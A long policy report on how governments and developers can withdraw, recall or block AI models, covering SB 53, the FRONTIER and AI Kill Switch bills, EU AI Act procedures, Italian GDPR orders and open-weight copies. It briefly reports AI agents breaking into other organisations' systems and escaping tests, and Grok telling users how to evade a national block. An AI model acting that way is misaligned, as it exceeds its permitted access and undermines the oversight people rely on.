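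A Tesla recall in 2023 shows how this works for software. On January 25, NHTSA told Tesla that its Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system, could behave dangerously at junctions, and asked for a recall. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but decided on February 7 to comply, and on February 15 it filed a recall covering 362,758 vehicles. The recall updated the software over the internet without withdrawing it first, so owners who already had the system could use it while they waited. Even with a cooperative manufacturer, the formal recall came three weeks after the request.

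### What state laws require after an incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. These include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

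Under SB 53, the attorney general could seek a penalty if a large developer promised in its safety framework to withdraw a model in certain circumstances and then didn't. The law does not let any official order a developer to take a model offline.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

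Illinois's SB 315, like the California and New York laws, appears to lack a shutdown power. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill describes SB 315 as closely related to those laws in a passage about transparency, audits and incident reporting, but a summary of another bill is only indirect evidence.

California nearly adopted a stricter law, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and operation of the model and its derivatives. An earlier draft had worried companies that publish weights, because it might have made them responsible for copies they couldn't reach. The final wording limited the duty to models and derivatives the developer controlled, which removed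 that problem but left out downloaded copies.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but it would not have let an official order a shutdown. The attorney general would have had to ask a court for an injunction. Developers would also have had to consider whether a sudden shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models without taking into account whether a system was used in high-risk settings.

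### Proposals for a federal power

The voluntary review under the June 2 executive order assesses a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", according to *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (Burg and Worcester, 2026). The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that the administration cut the review period from a planned 90 days to 30 and ruled out mandatory licensing. Officials who find a danger during the review can ask a company to delay the release, but the order gives them no power to require a delay or to withdraw a model after its release.

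Two bills from July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, would create such a power. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describe the first. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the text of the second.

| | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) |
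|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) |
| Who gives the order | The Commerce Secretary | The Department of Homeland Security |
| Grounds | An imminent catastrophic risk | Certain emergencies, including loss of control |
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Those with over $100 million in training computation and, if offered to others, at least $500 million in revenue the previous year |
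| Maximum penalty for defying an order | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

The AI Kill Switch Act would also require companies to keep a working means of shutting down their systems. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, but the bill may not cover such an attack. Broadband Breakfast points out that it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers systems offered to third parties, whereas the attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model. The revenue requirement could also exclude new models. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, for example, the model had no revenue from the previous year.

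Other proposals would control models before release. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, would ban anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without complying with a federal evaluation programme, with a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to the text on congress.wiki. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the federal government block models, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and override state AI laws. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists.

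### Proof, time limits and appeal

Days before the June letter, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Rozenshtein quotes him as wanting third-party assessment and protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". It is hard to provide these protections without making an emergency order as slow as a lawsuit.

The FRONTIER Act would require more evidence the longer an order lasts. The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order after only a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too close to wait. A provisional order would take effect when the company received it and expire after 45 days at most. To replace it with a final order, the Secretary would need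 a written finding that gives the facts and reasons behind it. The final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding.

The threshold is high. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable, material risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, engaging in serious misconduct without supervision, or escaping human control. Help with a cyberweapon counts only if it isn't otherwise publicly available. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5, that weaker models could do the same work, would therefore have been directly relevant to whether the order was lawful.

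*Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill, argues that the government would learn about many incidents but could act only on the largest. For example, a developer would have to report a loss of control even if it harmed nobody. Demanding more evidence for a shutdown than for a report is reasonable, but the bill applies the same high threshold to restricting a single feature, which does much less harm if the alarm is false. A lower threshold for mild restrictions would let officials act earlier without making shutdowns easier.

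The appeal process may be too slow to help a developer. A developer could request a hearing within 10 days of receiving a provisional order, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. Fable 5 was back in service sooner than that. The Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the bill lets the Secretary choose the hearing officer, so the department would review its own decision.

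With one exception, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The Secretary could therefore suspend a model for several weeks, let the order expire and perhaps never have to defend it in court. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would normally stay in force during the case. A better safeguard would be to let a court review provisional orders early, perhaps within a week and with secret evidence heard in private. The judge could leave the order in place while deciding.

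The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not prevent another export-control letter, since officials could cite concerns about foreign military intelligence instead of a catastrophe.

Lawmakers also disagree about whether federal law should override state laws. The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier models. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that prevents states from going further than federal law. On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would keep stricter state laws, but by November 26 she had not published new bill text.

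By December 4, Congress had not agreed on the main elements of a law, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026). In September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that relies largely on voluntary measures, including internal and external audits. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a Trump veto.

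## What European and other governments can order

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has given the European Commission, the EU's executive, a direct power to take a dangerous AI model off the market. Congress has not yet given US officials a similar power. The Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks. But the usual procedure takes weeks, and the fastest European orders against AI services have come from data-protection authorities.

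### Withdrawal and recall in the AI Act

The European Commission's online text of Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. A system is a complete product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and a model is one component of it. Withdrawing a system means preventing its supply on the EU market. Recalling a system that "deployers" already have means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. The Act doesn't count people who use a system only privately as deployers, so on a literal reading, disabling a chatbot on someone's own phone isn't a recall.

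Article 93 gives the Commission a separate power to have general-purpose models withdrawn or recalled, but the Act defines those terms only for AI systems. If the same definitions applied to models, withdrawing Fable 5 would keep it from new European customers, and recalling it would cut off existing ones. But a hosted model supplies something new with every answer, so withdrawing it might also cut off existing customers. The Commission could avoid this argument by listing exactly what the developer has to close, including access through partner clouds.

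The Commission formally "requests" these measures, but under Article 101 it can fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The Commission must hear the company before fining it, so a developer could keep a profitable model in service for weeks before any fine. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally grow until a company complies, but it doesn't clearly authorize them. The proposed FRONTIER Act in the United States is stricter because it would penalize each day of noncompliance.

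### From alert to fine

The procedure can start with a warning from the scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The European Commission recruited them to advise its AI Office, which supervises these models. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. A majority of the panel's members must approve the alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). That means 31 votes, which could be hard to collect over a weekend. The Commission can also act without an alert, for example after a complaint from a company that builds products on the model.

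Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and answers by a deadline it sets. If these aren't enough, or if there may be a risk to the whole EU, Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let it ask for the weights, the source code and any access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logs that would record what the testers do. It can appoint members of the scientific panel as testers without a public call for experts, which saves time.

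The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before asking for information, access or a measure. If the developer commits to reducing the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the case. This may be the quickest way to get a feature disabled when the developer is cooperative.

The table gives the shortest times in the rules and estimates of how fast each step could realistically go.

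| Step | Minimum time in the rules | Realistic minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Alert from the scientific panel (optional) | None | A few days |
| Information request | None; the Commission sets the deadline | 1–2 weeks |
| Evaluation of the model | None, but the AI Office must consult the Board | 2–4 weeks |
| Structured dialogue (optional) | None | Can run alongside the other steps |
| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall | 10 working days for the developer to comment, unless the matter is too urgent | 2 weeks |
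| Fine for refusing | 21 days for the developer to answer preliminary findings | Months |

The 10 working days come from a 2019 EU regulation on product safety checks. The AI Act extends that regulation's hearing rights to model developers. Without an alert, the information request, evaluation and hearing take about five to eight weeks in total, while Fable 5 was back in service in less than three weeks.

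The evaluation could easily take longer than four weeks. The Commission was still building its own secure test environments in September, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), so it might have to rely on outside experts or on the developer's machines.

### Two possible shortcuts

The Commission could require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model without first evaluating it. Under Article 93, it can require measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Restriction, withdrawal and recall are stronger measures, but the article requires only that they are necessary and appropriate. The Commission would still need good evidence, because EU courts can cancel a disproportionate measure, but it could use evidence from the developer or another government's testers. In a real emergency, it could also skip the hearing.

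The other shortcut is in the procedural rules, which took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. With convincing evidence and a prepared draft, either shortcut could probably produce an order in two to seven days.

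Interim measures require at least an apparent breach of the AI Act. If a developer had assessed and reduced the risks as the Act requires, and someone still found a jailbreak, the Commission might struggle to identify a breach. The rules also provide for interim measures only before the Commission opens formal proceedings that could lead to a fine.

A developer could also challenge the interim power itself. The AI Act authorizes the Commission to write detailed rules on evaluations and on procedural safeguards for fines, and an emergency ban is hard to describe as either. Article 101 doesn't list disobeying an interim order as a reason for a fine, although it does cover the underlying breach. A developer that challenges an order in the EU's General Court normally has to obey it in the meantime, unless the court suspends it. Article 93 therefore seems the safer legal basis for a fast withdrawal,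 even though the interim power looks better suited to emergencies.

### High-risk systems

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it has certain sensitive uses, such as hiring or deciding who gets a loan, or if it is a safety component of certain products. National authorities enforce most of the rules for these systems, but only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). When a company builds a product on its own model, the AI Office supervises the product too, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The AI Office would therefore be responsible for both ChatGPT and the model inside it, but a hospital software company that uses the same model would usually answer to a national authority.

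Article 20 of the EU AI Act places the first duty on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must tell its distributors and the organisations that use the system. If the system is dangerous, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

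If the provider doesn't act, a national authority can evaluate the system under Article 79 of the EU AI Act. If it finds a breach, it must order the provider to fix, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days, or sooner if it sets a shorter deadline. If the provider misses the deadline, the authority can ban the system in its own country. The European Commission and other member states then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case involves a practice the Act prohibits outright. If nobody objects, the ban counts as justified, and the other member states must take suitable action in their own markets.

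Article 73, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, gives the authority seven days to take appropriate measures after a report of a serious incident. Another article lets it act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. This is clearer than the rules for models, which allow interim measures only when there is an apparent breach.

These powers will matter more once the EU's rules for high-risk systems apply. The EU's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept the 15-day limit but delayed those rules. They now start on December 2, 2027, or on August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Until then, the breaches listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79* that authorities can act on are mainly prohibited practices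 and failures to label AI content.

Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned the sale and use of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### What developers promise in the Code of Practice

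Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act's rules on models. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under the safety chapter, a developer of one of the most advanced models sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and explains them to the AI Office. If a model's risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer promises not to release it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall it "as necessary". It also promises to add safeguards and reassess the risks before going ahead. This commitment is clearer than the OpenAI policy that METR quoted, because it expressly covers models already in service. But the developer still decides what is acceptable, and the code sets no deadline for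 withdrawal.

The code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. A developer has two days if its model has contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. It may have to report before it knows the cause. An early report would give the Commission time to use its own powers, though reporting doesn't oblige the developer to switch anything off.

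### What the Commission has done since August 2026

By early December, the Commission had not announced a request to withdraw or recall any general-purpose model. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal talks with developers as the Commission's "first tool of choice" and says the Commission may use its formal powers when those talks aren't enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests in late August. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler gives the date as August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives August 29, which seems less likely because it was a Saturday. The Office asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent other requests to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their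 training data.

On September 11, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, a reporter asked whether the European Commission could respond under the AI Act. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was warning about the Commission's powers and didn't name a model it planned to remove.

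The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on November 6, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* gives November 24 as the date of the replies. If that is right, this one step took 18 days, longer than the estimate in the table.

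Citing unnamed sources, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The article dated the requests to October, so there may have been an earlier round.

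These incidents are a difficult first case for the powers of withdrawal because they happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before release. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That might justify a fine, but the Commission can't withdraw a model that the developer never put on the market.

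Some campaigners want the Commission to go further. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories ask EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines. They also want the EU to get better at checking developers' claims, which would save time because officials who can test a model themselves don't have to wait for the developer's answers.

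### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, has acted much faster than the AI Act's procedure allows by using the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR lets a national authority limit or ban a company's use of personal data, temporarily or permanently.

On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed the titles of some users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later, the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, signed an urgent order requiring OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. Beyond the leak, the Garante found that OpenAI had not properly informed people about its use of their data, appeared to have no legal basis for training on it, sometimes produced false information about people, and didn't check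 users' ages.

The Garante published the order on March 31, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy that night. It refunded Italian subscribers for March. OpenAI left its API available, so Italian companies could keep using its models in their own products. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used an OpenAI model, also stayed online. People in Italy could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country.

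On April 11, the Garante listed what OpenAI had to do by the end of the month to get the order lifted. OpenAI published more information about how it used data, gave people a way to object to that use, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on April 28, four weeks after the shutdown. OpenAI did not have to change the model's weights, because the Garante had objected to how the company handled data, not to what the model could do.

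The order against DeepSeek came even faster. On January 28, 2025, the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot what data they collected and where they stored it, and gave them 20 days to reply. The companies answered that they didn't operate in Italy and that EU law didn't apply to them. The Garante called their answer completely insufficient and on January 30 ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

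DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores the day before. This stopped new downloads, but people who had the app could reportedly still use it, and at least some users could still reach the website. The weights were also still available to download from other sites. OpenAI had accepted the Garante's order and closed its own service, but DeepSeek denied the Garante's authority and so had less reason to do the same.

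A data-protection authority can move this quickly because one official can sign an order, the board can confirm it later, and nobody has to test the model first. But the authority can act only against the misuse of personal data, and a model that explains how to attack a power grid may be dangerous without breaking any privacy rule.

The Italian route has also become slower for companies with a European headquarters. OpenAI had no EU office in March 2023, so any national authority could act against it directly. Since February 2024, an Irish subsidiary has been responsible for European users' data, so Ireland's authority is now the lead regulator. Under Article 66 of the GDPR, the Garante can still act alone in exceptional and urgent cases, but its order can last no more than three months and applies only in Italy.

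### The United Kingdom, China and South Korea

Outside the EU, governments also rely mainly on laws about data and online content. Where a law sets a speed, the table uses it, and the other speeds are estimates.

| Country | Power | Trigger | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The data-protection regulator can ban a use of personal data (Data Protection Act 2018) | A breach of data-protection law | 24 hours' notice if urgent; otherwise the company can usually wait until the time to appeal has passed |
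| United Kingdom | A court can make internet providers or app stores restrict a service, at the request of the regulator Ofcom (Online Safety Act 2023) | A breach by a service the Act covers, usually one that continues or risks serious harm | Weeks to months; faster with an interim order |
| China | Officials can suspend a generative AI service, or have a foreign one blocked (Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023) | For a suspension, a serious violation or a refusal to correct one; for a block, a breach of Chinese rules | No fixed notice period; possibly the same day |
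| South Korea | The science ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation (AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026) | A breach of the Act's duties, such as those on labelling and safety | Probably weeks, because the ministry investigates first |
| South Korea | The privacy commission can recommend or order corrections (Personal Information Protection Act) | A breach of data-protection law | Days to weeks |

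The UK has no law that lets an official order a general-purpose model offline simply because it is dangerous. The 24-hour notice under data-protection law is the closest thing to an emergency power, and it has the same limit as the Italian orders.

Chinese officials probably have the most flexible powers in the table. The 2023 rules require a company that finds illegal content in its model's answers to stop producing it, take steps such as retraining the model, and report the matter. Illegal content includes political speech that the government forbids, so officials can use the same power to remove a model that is dangerous or politically inconvenient. Companies also have to register many public chatbots with the authorities, so officials know whom to contact. Officials can act quickly, but with few of the safeguards that Krikorian found missing from the US order, such as published thresholds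 and independent review.

South Korea's privacy commission recommended that DeepSeek suspend its app, and DeepSeek agreed, stopping new downloads in the country on February 15, 2025. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website still worked, so the commission advised users not to enter personal information. Downloads resumed on April 28, after DeepSeek had changed some of its practices. The recommendation took effect quickly because DeepSeek didn't contest it, but it did little for existing users.

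### Blocking Grok in January 2026

When a developer is abroad and doesn't cooperate, a government can order companies within its borders to block access to its model. Several governments did this to xAI's chatbot, Grok, after people used it to create sexual images of real women and children and posted them on X.

Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, 2026, Malaysia blocked it the next day, and the Philippines did so later that week. None of them needed a judgment against xAI or access to its servers, because they could order local internet providers to block it.

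A common way to block a site is through the domain name system (DNS), which internet providers use to look up the numerical address for a site's name. Under a block, the provider gives users no address or a false one. A provider can make this change within hours, but users can get around it by choosing a different DNS service or using a VPN. Providers can also block the numerical address, which is harder to evade but may cut off unrelated services that share it.

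Grok was especially easy to reach because it is also part of X, which stayed online. Users in Malaysia could still send requests to Grok's account on X, and Grok explained in one reply that a VPN or a change of DNS settings would get around the block. To stop this, the government would have had to block X as well, which would have cut off millions of people who had nothing to do with the images.

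Even a block that people can evade can reduce harm, since many won't bother to evade it. Blocking works much less well against someone determined to misuse a model, who has the strongest reason to install a VPN. Blocks also put pressure on the company. In mid-January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user anywhere. The Philippines restored access later that month, Malaysia on January 23, and Indonesia on February 1, after receiving assurances from the company. The blocks probably contributed to the change, but so did investigations in Britain and elsewhere, and their effects are hard to separate.

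European officials are putting similar pressure on intermediaries. On the first day of the EU's ban on AI systems that create sexual images without consent, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps on their services, The Brussels Times reports. App stores can remove an app in every EU country without the developer's help, but they can't remove a website or a copy already on someone's phone.

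### When one country's order removes a model everywhere

The Italian order took ChatGPT offline only in Italy, whereas the US letter of June 2026 removed Fable 5 worldwide. OpenAI could identify most people in Italy by their IP addresses, but Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. A government that wants to limit an order's effects should therefore base the order on a distinction the developer can already make, such as location or account type.

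An order under the AI Act would probably resemble Italy's, because the Act defines making a model available as supplying it on the EU market. A developer could comply by blocking European users and customers while serving everyone else. Cloud customers would be harder to separate by location. An American company with an office in Madrid might use one account for all its staff, and the developer would have to decide whether to cut off the office or the whole company.

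European law might allow a worldwide order in some cases. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that privacy law didn't require Google to remove links from its search results worldwide, but that EU law didn't forbid an authority from ordering this where appropriate. Enforcing such an order against an American AI company would be harder. The Commission could fine the company a percentage of its worldwide turnover, but it has no authority over servers in the US, and US officials might tell the company to ignore the order.

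The government of the developer's home country can order a worldwide shutdown directly, because it has authority over the company's staff, offices and often its servers. The United States and China therefore have far more control over leading hosted models than any other country. A British hospital could lose access to a model because of a decision in Washington, with no right to be heard there.

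A developer may also apply a local order everywhere. Running a separate European version means maintaining and testing two sets of safeguards, and a fault that worries one regulator will often worry others. A single worldwide change is simpler when the fix costs little, as with Grok's image editing, but a developer is more likely to block the model only in the country that issued the order if complying means withdrawing a valuable model.

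Whether a local withdrawal is enough depends on who gets hurt. If a chatbot harms the people who use it, as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o did, withdrawing it in Europe protects people in Europe. If criminals use a model to attack hospitals, a European withdrawal could make things worse. An attacker outside Europe could still use the model against a hospital in Spain, while the hospital's security team could no longer use it for defence.

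## Weights that others have already copied

An order against a hosted model can name the company that runs the servers. People may have downloaded thousands of copies of an open-weight model, and no single order or switch covers them all. The developer can still make the model harder to find and sometimes harder to use.

### Why one copy is enough

A downloaded model runs without contacting its developer and works just as well on a machine that has never been online. The weights are ordinary files that free programs from other organisations can load, so the developer cannot disable the model remotely.

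Copies are also exact, which anyone can confirm by comparing checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents that change if the file does. A stranger's copy with the same checksum as the developer's file works just as well.

Suppose people have downloaded a model 100,000 times and the developer persuades 99% of them to delete it. That would leave 1,000 copies. If each holder then gave a copy to one new person a day, there would be more than 100,000 copies again within a week. Starting from a single copy, it would take 17 days. Each holder would have to be about 99.9993% likely to delete their copy for there to be even a 50% chance that none survived.

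Real download counts can be higher. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, recorded about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, by early September 2026, soon after its release. If each download were a separate copy, deleting 99% of them would leave about 4,100. The count probably overstates the number of holders, because automated systems may download the same files repeatedly, but it also misses copies that people pass on in other ways.

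One of those ways is BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users' computers send each other pieces of a file, with no central server to shut down. A torrent stops working when nobody online is sharing the files, although Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises links to open models that "can never be taken down". Volunteers also keep copies on Hugging Face, the main download site, where the *backups* page lists 15 models, including a 685-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1.

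Many more people can store a large model than can run it. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* reports that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs a server with several AI chips. But its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

### Five withdrawals and what survived

| Model | What the owner did | What remained |
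|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (Meta), March 2023 | Sent copyright notices after a leak | Torrents and new uploads |
| WizardLM-2 (Microsoft), April 2024 | Deleted it hours after release | Copies on GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (Runway), August 2024 | Deleted its download page | Copies under other accounts |
| Gemma (Google), around November 1, 2025 | Removed it from the AI Studio website | API access and the downloadable weights |
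| Mage-Flow (Microsoft), reportedly July 2026 | Deleted its download pages | Copies that users shared |

Meta offered LLaMA on February 24, 2023 to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a torrent of the whole package appeared on the forum 4chan. In *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, the two senators complained that the model was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight". In July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

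Microsoft's researchers deleted WizardLM-2 because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. They apologised and promised to run the test before re-releasing the model, according to teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM 2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing*. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again, so the untested version was still available elsewhere.

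Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, after the model had been public for almost two years. In December 2023, Stanford researchers had found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in the web collection that the model's training data came from, and they recommended that sites stop distributing versions without safeguards. Runway gave no public reason for the deletion. It mainly inconvenienced people who had been using the official source, because programs that fetched the model by name from Runway's page could no longer download it until their developers switched to a copy.

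Google acted after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented an allegation of sexual misconduct against her. The company said it had never meant consumers to use the model for factual questions. Of the five withdrawals, this one probably came closest to achieving its aim, because Google only wanted to keep casual users away from the model, not to recover the weights.

The case of Mage-Flow, an image generator, is the least certain. *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, a short anonymous post, reports that the model's Hugging Face pages returned errors and that users recommended other copies. The post gives no reason for the removal.

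### What the owner can still do

Removing a model from the main download site stops people who won't look elsewhere. Nobody seems to have measured how many people that is. The owner of a page can delete it in minutes, but has to persuade the site to remove other people's copies. In October 2026, Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader advertised for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found similar models still on the site a month later, some from the same uploader. Hugging Face bans models designed for breaking into systems, but it is less clear whether the ban covers models that only lack safeguards.

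A developer can end a licence only if its terms allow it. Microsoft had released WizardLM-2 under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that grants permission irrevocably, so the people who uploaded it again were probably acting legally. Meta's licence for its later Llama models lets the company end the agreement with a user who breaks the terms, and the user must then delete the model. Google's terms for earlier Gemma models reserved a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but Google has no remote connection to a downloaded copy. Criminal gangs won't obey a licence, but large companies usually will because they can be found and sued.

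Copyright notices can remove many public copies at once. In a notice dated March 20, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove a repository for downloading LLaMA. Most of the repositories copied from it appeared to contain the same material, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403 of them. But this did not affect the torrent. In the United States, an uploader can also dispute a notice, and the site must then normally restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. It isn't clear that the owner would win, because US copyright protects human authorship and an automated process produces the weights.

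When a model is too large for most people to run, the cloud companies that host it are a better target for a rollback request. If they all dropped Kimi K3, most of its users would lose access, even those who could store the files. Z.ai has kept some influence over such companies. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* reports that the GLM-5.3 licence requires hosting companies above a certain revenue to undergo a security review by Z.ai. But a host in another country may ignore a request, and a well-funded attacker can rent chips and run the model privately. Smaller models also catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models within a year.

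A developer can publish a repaired successor, but this only helps if users switch to it. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022 after filtering sexual images out of its training data. Many users disliked the results and stayed with version 1.5. Users are more likely to switch when the fault harms them, as with a coding model that introduces security holes, and when the new version is also more capable.

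Warnings are similarly limited because they help only people who want to avoid the harm. The developer may not know who has the model unless it required users to register before downloading. Attackers can also use a detailed warning to learn which version to look for.

The remaining option is to protect the possible victims. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences regardless of which model a customer used. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Browser makers can reduce that danger by shortening the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it. Such defences can take months to build, but they also work against stolen models and models not yet released.

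### Release, leak and theft

The owner's legal position depends on how the weights got out.

| How the weights got out | Main legal remedies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate release | Claims for breaking the licence | People who follow the licence can keep the model |
| Leak by an approved user | Contract claim against that user; copyright notices to websites | Later holders never signed the contract |
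| Theft | Criminal prosecution; trade-secret claims; court seizure | The thief may be abroad, and publication ends the secrecy |

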